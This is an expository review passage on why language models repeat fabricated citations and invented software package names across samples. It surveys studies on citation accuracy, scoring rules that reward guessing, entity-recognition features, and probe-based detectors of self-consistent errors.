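Errors are also less common in references to highly cited papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but had mistakes, and 17 matched no real paper. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in the training data. Among the papers that existed, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (*r* = 0.75). The model began to recall papers rather than compose plausible ones at around 90 citations. From about 1,250 citations, it reproduced the whole reference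 almost word for word.

Titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than coauthors and journals, which stayed mostly wrong until a paper had roughly 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suspects that GPT-4.1 seldom recalls the year and instead estimates it from when research on the topic was most active. If so, every session would tend towards the same few years whether or not the paper exists, so agreement on the year would be especially weak evidence that it does.

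A model can blend the details of even very famous papers. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", dated it 2023, and credited it to Ian Goodfellow and six coauthors. This team published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, but neither is a review. Niimi counts the citation as a faulty version of the 2020 paper, which had 19,612 citations. It would be a fabrication under the rule that Agrawal's annotators applied to subtitles. Niimi attributes the error to interference, in which similar and often repeated records merge into one that matches none of them, but he offers the underlying mechanism only as an analogy with associative memory.

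Niimi generated each list only once, so the study cannot show that the same blend would recur. It does make recurrence plausible, because a blend of the most cited papers on a topic draws on far fewer names and phrases than a blend of obscure ones. Niimi also cites earlier research in which models favoured highly cited papers even more than human authors do.

### Scoring that rewards a best guess

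Associations explain which names a model is likely to guess, but not why it guesses at all. Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the GPT-4 study, took up that question with Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They treat the pretrained model as a judge of statements. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

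$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model produces a falsehood, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the judge is wrong on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must generate false ones. Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

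The inequality covers the total probability of error, whether it falls on one wrong answer or is spread over hundreds. In the same study, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the real date is in the autumn. DeepSeek-V3 guessed each time, as GPT-4 did with the operations research book, but a person's name gives no hint of a date. For guesses to agree, something in the question has to favour one answer.

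Training after pretraining can strengthen that preference. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A well-calibrated model that is 40% confident in an answer should give that answer in about 40% of samples. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers and does not require the model to show its uncertainty in this way. The researchers also mention proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output, a failure known as mode collapse. These results concern multiple choice and idealised languages, so they support the idea that later training narrows a model's answers to open questions but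 do not demonstrate it.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can never score worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The same rule also rewards giving the same guess every time, though the researchers do not develop this point. Suppose that, on the evidence a model has, one pair of authors has a 40% chance of being right and six other pairs have 10% each:

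| Policy | Expected score | Chance that three samples all name the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Guess in proportion to the chances | 0.22 | 0.064 |
| Always name the favourite | 0.40 | 1 |

Guessing each answer in proportion to its probability scores 0.4² + 6 × 0.1², or 0.22. A model trained hard to maximise this score would learn to give the most likely answer every time, so its samples would agree completely on an answer that was wrong 60% of the time. No answer is right for an invented book, but the model may still respond as it learned to with real books.

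Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.5 the deduction is one point. Naming the favourite, which has a 40% chance of being right, would then score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model would do better to abstain. Some newer models often decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Researchers can partly see how a model comes to answer or decline by examining its internals.

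### Recognising a name without knowing the paper

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones.

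The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. Gemma normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it called him a baseball player and gave a birth date of 1 August 1994. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. The known-name feature had a smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly overall, and the results were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

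*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) notes that later work confirmed the role of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it could not do so with confidence. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Some other interventions did not have the expected effect, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

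The Karpathy answer credits a real paper to the wrong person, so it is not a fabricated citation. Here a famous name led to a likely title, whereas in the Hillier case a familiar title led to likely names. The answer also suggests that fame contributes to agreement in two ways. The model is less likely to decline when it recognises a name, and its associations with that name then make one answer more likely than the others. An obscure name or title has neither effect, so the model declines or its guesses vary.

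Nobody has shown that this happened inside GPT-4, and Gemma's features give a reason for doubt. They marked "Yellow Submarine" as a known song and "Turquoise Submarine" as an unknown one, so a small change to a famous title can be enough to prevent recognition. GPT-4 may have recognized "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" because it contains the whole real title, but that is a guess.

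Models also differ in what they do when recognition fails. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions. On 153 obscure questions whose answers were probably in its training data, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never declined. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training ended. Pushing the model's internal state in one direction could make it start with a refusal, but only about a third of those replies ended as refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and didn't change the right answers. Kazei found no single feature for making things up and concludes that the model does this by default when it lacks a fact. Haiku declines by default, so it gives a false answer because something has suppressed its refusal, whereas Qwen does so because nothing has triggered one.

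The split appears in other models too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence and found that some often declined to answer about little-known people, while others never declined and always wrote a confident biography. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work on familiarity to a Polish model and found that refusals were as easy to suppress as to induce.

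Inside a model, getting a reference's authors right may be largely separate from getting its title right. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine models and found that the author list was the part most often wrong. When asked for fifteen references at once, models got the authors right less than 14% of the time and the title right 11% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the internal state of one model, Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier trained on one part of the reference detected errors well in that part (AUC 0.81 to 0.92) but performed close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59).

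They also found small groups of neurons that affected particular parts of a reference. Amplifying the title group fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching the group off raised it to 82.8%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. With only about 100 references in each condition, the 6.5-point gain is uncertain, but the drop under amplification is too large to be chance. If the signs of a wrong title are separate from the signs of a wrong author, a model can consistently name the same authors for a book whose title it invented, and asking for the authors again would not reveal the error.

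## Repeating the same request: references and software packages

The operations research book example covers only one title and one model. Two larger studies repeated whole requests and tracked which answers recurred, one for scholarly references and the other for software package names. References that recurred usually belonged to real works, but many invented package names came back every time.

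### A reference that comes up twice

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser, a civil engineer at Clemson University, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser used two prompts for each topic, one asking for the most influential papers and one for advances since 2020, and ran each prompt three times. The instructions told the models to list at least eight papers per answer and to cite only papers they were confident existed. Software then looked up the references in the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

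| Titles | Share that matched a real work | Odds of a match | Odds compared with the first row of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one of three runs | 28.6% | 0.40 | 1 |
| In two or three runs | 88.9% | 8.0 | 20 |
| From one model only | 16.5% | 0.20 | 1 |
| From two models | 87.4% | 6.9 | 35 |
| From three or more models | 95.6% | 21.7 | 110 |

Naser gives these gains as ratios of percentages, 3.1-fold for repetition and 5.8-fold for three or more models. Odds show the size of the gap better, because a rate of 16.5% can rise only about sixfold before reaching 100%.

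Most of the gain between models came with the second one. The match rate was 87.4% for titles given by two models, 91.8% for three, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. For most pairs of models, the titles that both gave made up 15% to 25% of those that either gave, but for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same family, the figure was 54%. Related models can share their errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different families.

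The factors of 20, 35 and 110 are odds ratios, which compare one group of titles with another. Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood ratio, which compares how often real titles come up again with how often invented ones do. If *R* means that a title comes up again, the two are related by

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{real})\,/\,P(R \mid \text{invented})}{P(\neg R \mid \text{real})\,/\,P(\neg R \mid \text{invented})}$$

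The top of the fraction is the likelihood ratio for a title that comes up again, and the bottom is the likelihood ratio for one that does not. Failing to come up again counts against a title, so the bottom is less than 1 and the top must be less than 20. How much less depends on how many titles came up again. If half of them did, the top would be about 5.6, and if a fifth did, about 11.7. If half came up again, someone who gave a title even odds and then saw it again should raise its probability to 85%, rather than the 95% they would get by multiplying the odds by 20.

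The comparison also pools very different models and fields. The share of references that failed to match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. An accurate model in a well-documented field probably repeats itself more and also makes fewer errors. Some of the twenty-fold gap may therefore come from differences between models and fields, and if so, repetition would be less informative for someone who uses one model in one field.

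### What counted as a match

Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted a score of 80 or more as a match. A real paper cited without its subtitle can score below 80. If the subtitle contains half the title's words, the citation earns 30 points for the title and 70 in total, even when the authors and year are right.

Narrow misses of this kind were common. Of the references that failed to match, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range that Naser calls "probable real". When a model with web search checked 75 references from this range, it classified 71 as genuine. Another 31% of the failures scored between 50 and 64, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. If references scoring 65 or higher count as real, the share without a match falls from 41.7% to 17.4%.

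But references classed as "probable real" can also be invented. GPT-4 produced the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". Four of its seven different words make up the whole title of Hillier and Lieberman's textbook, "Introduction to Operations Research". If GPT-4's reference also listed those two authors and the right year, it would score 74, although no such book exists.

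The scoring also affects the comparison between repeated and unrepeated titles. If a model has only partly memorized a real paper and words its title differently in each run, each version may count as a separate title that appeared once, and each may score too low to match. A paper that the model has memorized exactly will both repeat and match. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect how well the model has memorized real papers rather than whether the papers exist.

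Naser did not separately analyse the repeated titles that failed to match, which made up 11.1% of all repeated titles. They could be real works that the scoring missed, garbled versions of real works, or fabrications that the model produces consistently. If 58.3% of the failures were real among both repeated and unrepeated titles, real works would make up about 95% of the repeated titles and 70% of the others. The odds ratio would then be about 9 instead of 20, so repetition would still be useful evidence, but weaker.

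### References picked from a list

The rates for the two kinds of prompt are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate. References failed to match 74.1% of the time when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% of the time when it asked for influential work, but 41.7% of the time overall. An overall rate cannot be lower than both of its parts, so unless the rates count different things, at least 16,700 of the 69,557 references must have come from some other kind of prompt.

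The appendix to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a likely source. In another part of the experiment, the models chose the five most relevant papers from a list of candidates. Based on the total number of responses, each model could have given 606 of these answers, which would contain 3,030 choices. The 606 answers from memory, at eight references each, would add 4,848. A third set of prompts told the models not to cite anything, and they didn't. The total would therefore be 7,878, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual total of 7,824.

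Naser does not say that the agreement figures exclude papers chosen from lists. Including those papers would inflate the figures, because models that choose from the same list will often choose the same papers, and the listed papers were presumably real. The list would be a common cause of agreement built into the experiment. If half of the repeated titles came from a list and all of those matched, the match rate for the other half would be 77.8%, not 88.9%.

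The audit also left out the largest models of its time, models specialised for reasoning, and systems that search for references before they answer. Naser says the results apply to small and mid-sized models that answer from memory.

Even for those models, more than a quarter of the titles that came up once were real, so keeping only the repeated titles would discard real papers. Most of the real papers lost this way are probably less famous ones. Depending on the model, the typical confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields.

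Naser infers from these results that hallucinated citations are "stochastic and variable", while real ones are "stable and convergent". The figures do not establish this, because they measure the share of repeated titles that are real, not the share of fabricated titles that repeat. Measuring the second share requires starting with known fabrications and repeating the request.

### Invented names that return in all ten runs

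Joseph Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same request in a study of software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Package names suit this kind of experiment because they are short and software can compare them exactly with the registry's list. Citations are harder to count because they may have a wrong subtitle or a missing coauthor.

*We Have a Package for You!* (2024) examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the package registries. The average share of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

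The researchers then took a random sample of 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each prompt ten more times. For this test they used Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. They counted how often the original invented name came back:

| Times the name came back in ten further runs | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | about 3% |
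| Two to nine times | about 15% |
| Every time | 43% |

The two middle figures follow from the researchers' statement that 58% of the names came back more than once. All four models showed the same two peaks, at zero and ten.

This pattern suggests two kinds of invention. For some prompts the model strongly prefers one invented name, and for others it draws from many names, each with a low probability. The pattern would not arise if every name were equally likely to return. If that chance were one half in each run, only about one name in a thousand would return in all ten runs, and about one in a thousand would never return. The earlier calculation of a ceiling on repetition assumed the same two kinds of invention, although only one fabrication in ten had a dominant wording there.

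The share is higher here partly because the researchers included only names that appeared in the first run, and names that a model has a high probability of generating are more likely to appear there. This sample is the relevant one for a user, who also starts with a name that has already appeared.

Tests with different sampling settings support the same conclusion. When Spracklen and colleagues stopped the models from drawing improbable tokens, the share of invented names rose slightly, so unlucky draws of such tokens cannot explain most of the inventions at ordinary settings. They do matter at high temperatures: at the highest setting, 31.8% of GPT-3.5's package names were invented, compared with 5.8% in the main experiment.

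A model may also reject an invented name that it produced itself. When the researchers asked whether a name was a valid Python package, GPT-4 Turbo distinguished invented names from real ones in its own output with precision and recall of 0.89. CodeLlama classified most names as valid and did much worse. The researchers did not report whether invented names that recurred in every run were harder to recognise. If GPT-4 Turbo rejected those names too, repetition would show only that the model tends to write them in code, even though it rejects them when asked.

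### Counting names and counting appearances

Some later work seems to contradict the finding that invented names often recur. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined code from real conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. They found 285 invented Python package names, of which 210 appeared only once. They then sent some of the same users' prompts to five newer models, which invented 21 JavaScript package names, each appearing only once. The researchers conclude that newer models make one-off mistakes instead of repeatedly inventing the same package.

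The Python figures for the newer models cannot support this, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues report 47 different invented names but also say that 132 appeared only once. The JavaScript result is clear but small, and it doesn't show whether a name recurs when the same prompt is repeated. They counted names across different prompts and ran each prompt only once, so a name that one prompt would produce every time could still appear only once.

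Even when researchers repeat a prompt, the share of invented names that recur depends on how they count them. Suppose ten prompts each produce one invented name per run. Four of the prompts produce the same name every time, and the other six produce a new name every time. After three runs there are 4 + 18 = 22 different names, and only four of them, or 18%, have repeated. But of the ten names from the first run, four recur, which is 40%. The model's behavior is the same in both counts, but the first percentage is lower because each prompt that produces new names adds three to the list, while each of the others adds only one.

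The same difference appears in counts across models. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the different invented names came from only one model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same set of prompts once on each of five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Only 104 of the 2,282 different invented names (4.6%) came from all five models, but those names accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

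Churilov also found that some of the shared names in an earlier version of the study were not errors. In Python, the name that a program uses to load a package can differ from the name under which the registry lists it. Of the 121 Python names that all five models had supposedly invented, 26 came only from correct loading statements, which the check had wrongly counted as errors. Agreement on an answer that fails a check may therefore point to a fault in the check, and Naser's repeated titles without a match could include similar cases.

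*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers gave six models 2,794 programming tasks in Rust, a language for low-level software, and found that 22% of the package names in the code did not exist. Nearly half of these were names of real components of the language, such as "thread", that the models had used as if they were separate packages. Counting each name once, 55% of these component names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. As with the textbook by Hillier and Lieberman, an error seems more likely to recur when it is close to something real.

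Some of that overlap may come from the software that read the code. Five of the ten most frequent names, including "trefcell" and "thashset", are the letter *t* followed by the name of a real Rust component. Programmers often write a tab as a backslash and a *t*, so the software may have attached that *t* to correct names, making the models appear to share errors they hadn't made.

Researchers have looked for patterns in the invented names, with mixed results. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to deleted packages, though they had expected many such cases. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. Most of the invented names were not simple misspellings, and almost half differed from the nearest real name by six or more characters. In Churilov's smaller group of 104 names from all five models, 54 were one character away from a registered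 name. Churilov suggests that the models learned informal names from the same tutorials or extended a naming pattern too far, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

### Two different probabilities

Invented names can reappear often when the same request is repeated, even if most of the names that reappear are real. The share of reappearing names that are invented depends on how often invented names reappear, how often real names do, and what share of all the names are real.

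The table below illustrates this with the package figures. In it, 43% of invented names return in all ten further runs, as in the experiment. The 80% figure for real names is an assumption, because Spracklen and colleagues did not measure how often those return. The two columns use the share of invented names for GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%) and for the average open model (21.7%).

| Out of 10,000 names from a first run | GPT-4 Turbo | Average open model |
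|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 359 | 2,170 |
| Invented names that return every time | 154 | 933 |
| Real names | 9,641 | 7,830 |
| Real names that return every time | 7,713 | 6,264 |
| Share of the returning names that are real | 98.0% | 87.0% |

If GPT-4 Turbo gives the same name in all ten runs, that name is almost certainly real, even though 43% of the names it invents also appear in all ten. This is mostly because 96.4% of all the names it gave were real. For the average open model, appearing in all ten runs raises the probability that a name is real from 78.3% to 87.0%.

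The assumption about real names has a limited effect on the result. Even if every real name returned every time, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.43, so ten matches after a name's first appearance would multiply the odds that the package exists by only about 2.3. If real names returned in all ten runs only 43% of the time, the matches would be no evidence that the package exists.

Reruns may be better at identifying invented names than at confirming real ones. Of the invented names, 39% never reappeared. If 5% of real names also never reappeared, which is again an assumption, a name's failure to reappear would divide the odds that the package exists by about eight.

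References may recur less often. If between a fifth and a half of all the titles in Naser's audit came up again, then about 4% to 13% of the titles that failed to match did so, far below the rate for packages. Some of the difference comes from counting distinct titles instead of following the titles from a first run, and three runs give a title fewer chances to return than ten. The request probably matters too. A reference has many more words that can vary than a package name does, and the audit's prompts asked for several papers on a broad topic, while a programming task may call for one particular package.

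So Naser may be right that most fabricated references vary, at least in the models and topics the audit covered. The same figures are also consistent with a minority that return every time, which repetition cannot expose. To measure that minority, someone would have to rerun the prompts that produced known fabricated references, as Spracklen and colleagues did with packages.

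## Wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample

Tan and colleagues studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. They used factual questions with known answers, which are easier to mark than references.

For each question they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all the samples had the same meaning:

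$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_{15} \equiv r_0$$

Here *r*₀ is the answer at temperature 0, and ≡ means that two answers entail each other, as in semantic entropy. An error counted as inconsistent if even one sample differed in meaning.

The low temperature makes an error more likely to pass this test. Suppose a model gives a one-word wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. At temperature 1, all fifteen samples would give the wrong answer about 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and all fifteen would be wrong about 83% of the time.

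Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make. Agreement isn't necessarily worse evidence in a larger model, because larger models also give more right answers.

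The researchers leave the cause open. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from the supervised training that comes later.

### How well detectors find repeated errors

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject. In one, all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors, and in the other they were all inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so a difference in performance could not come from the amount of training data. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

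| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Chen and colleagues trained probes to find errors in references. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal, or hidden, states.

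Semantic entropy cannot flag these errors, because they are by definition consistent across samples and so score about 0, the lowest possible score. Right answers that vary a little score higher and look more suspect, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. If every self-consistent error scored exactly 0, an AUROC of 0.461 would mean that about 8% of the right answers had varied.

The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. Token probability was a weak guide to these errors, and for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ it scored 0.457, worse than guessing. Asking the model whether its answer was correct scored between 0.53 and 0.75 across four models and both subjects, so a model that repeats a wrong answer often endorses it when asked. GPT-4 Turbo may likewise endorse the package names it invented in every run.

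Probes did best on these errors. A probe that measured only the model's consistency would have scored 0.5 or less, as semantic entropy did, so the hidden states must carry some information about correctness that does not appear in the samples. Some of that information may be about which topics are difficult rather than which answers are true, which would help explain why probes did worse when they were trained on a different set of questions.

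### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom share their self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6%.

The researchers used this to build a better detector. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which reads them without writing anything. A separate probe then scores the answer from the second model's hidden states, and the final score combines the two probes:

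$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The weight λ is whichever value works best on a validation set. For self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set of questions, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on one set and tested on the other. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the best AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866.

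The gain seems to have two sources, which a comparison of second models helps to separate. All four judged answers by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

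The small Llama was slightly worse at detecting errors than Qwen2.5-7B itself, but the two together did better than either alone, so each must have detected errors that the other missed. With the large models, nearly all the improvement came from relying on the larger model rather than from combining the two. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions correctly.

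The same point applies to the 9.6% figure. Llama 3.1 70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, so the overlap is probably low partly because Llama answered some of the questions correctly. But two models with unrelated errors would hardly ever give the same wrong answer to an open question, so 9.6% is still more than coincidence would produce.

### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues kept each question's wording fixed and varied only the random draws. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt instead. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the options or of the worked examples. They call the resulting changes of answer prompt multiplicity, and measure it by a quantity called ambiguity:

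$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\; \mathbb{1}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\right]$$

*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) is the answer that model *G* gives to question *x*ₖ under prompt *p*ᵢ, so ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers. One deviating prompt is enough for a question to count, so testing more prompts can raise this share but not lower it.

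On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat had an accuracy of 34.8%, which varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. But its individual answers kept changing, giving it an ambiguity of 60.5%. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.6%, but an ambiguity of only 31.0%, so its errors were much more stable.

One question describes a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version, further trained to follow instructions, always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A user who tried several prompts would notice the base version's inconsistency but not the Instruct version's error.

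Whether an error persists also depends on the type of question. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, most errors persisted when the prompt changed. Those misconceptions are widespread on the web, so the training text is a likely shared cause. On Med-HALT, the models seem to have been guessing much of the time.

Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can also show that samples agree on a position rather than on an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 difficult science questions and drew 50 samples for each order. The content of the most common answer stayed the same under every order for 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and only 35% with GPT-4.1 mini. Fifty samples may all say "C" partly because the model tends to choose C. A request for a reference has no options to shuffle, but a user can run a similar test by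 rewording it.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested what detectors respond to. For four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, they compared each model's average score for right and wrong answers, and then for answers that were stable or unstable across prompts. Using three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each type. Average scores for stable and unstable answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12. Those for right and wrong answers differed significantly in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA.

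Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect consistency, not correctness. This is a little too strong. They tested whether average scores differ across models, not how well a detector sorts individual answers, and half of the comparisons for correctness found a difference. But the detectors' failure on TruthfulQA, where errors are mostly stable, fits the poor results that Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors.

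Giving the models passages retrieved from Wikipedia made more of their answers both correct and stable. It also made many previously stable errors vary, because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. Ganesh and colleagues treat this as a new source of inconsistency. But it could help users who check answers by asking again, since they can notice an error that varies.

### Results from 2026

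Most of these models are old or small. Ding's study used 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from three versions of GPT-4.1, which are somewhat newer. Ding later ran a smaller test on Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

| Model | Most common answer right, all questions | Right when at least 80% of samples agreed | Likelihood ratio of such agreement |
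|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

The last column follows from the other two. Strong agreement among GPT-4.1's samples multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.2, mainly because strong agreement was so common. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of GPT-4.1's results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it, even though they used different prompts. In both families, the larger model's samples agreed more than the mid-sized model's, but its answers were no more accurate.

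Ding warns that a few of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so some of these confident answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. The Claude figures are also based on few questions. Because the questions are hard, agreement is probably better evidence of a correct answer on easier ones.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that more self-consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it. Consistency is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another, but these results don't justify distrusting a particular answer because it is consistent.

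Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, which rules out differences in size or training data. The measure was the chance that two wrong samples for the same question coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

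*C* is the fraction of ordered pairs of wrong samples that give the same answer. If three of five wrong samples give 12 and the other two give 15, *C* is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised *C* in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. It also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

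The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting captured about the same share of the possible improvement in mathematics with reasoning as without it. Agreement remained a good guide on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC for the smaller model of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. Althoubi also weighted the votes by various measures of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

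Researchers disagree about whether errors become more repeatable as models grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits errors into bias (a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer) and variance (scatter between samples). In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. It also rose when models reasoned for longer. These results may be compatible with the other findings, because the trivia and science questions that Tan and colleagues used are probably closer to the easy end, and Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than longer with shorter reasoning.

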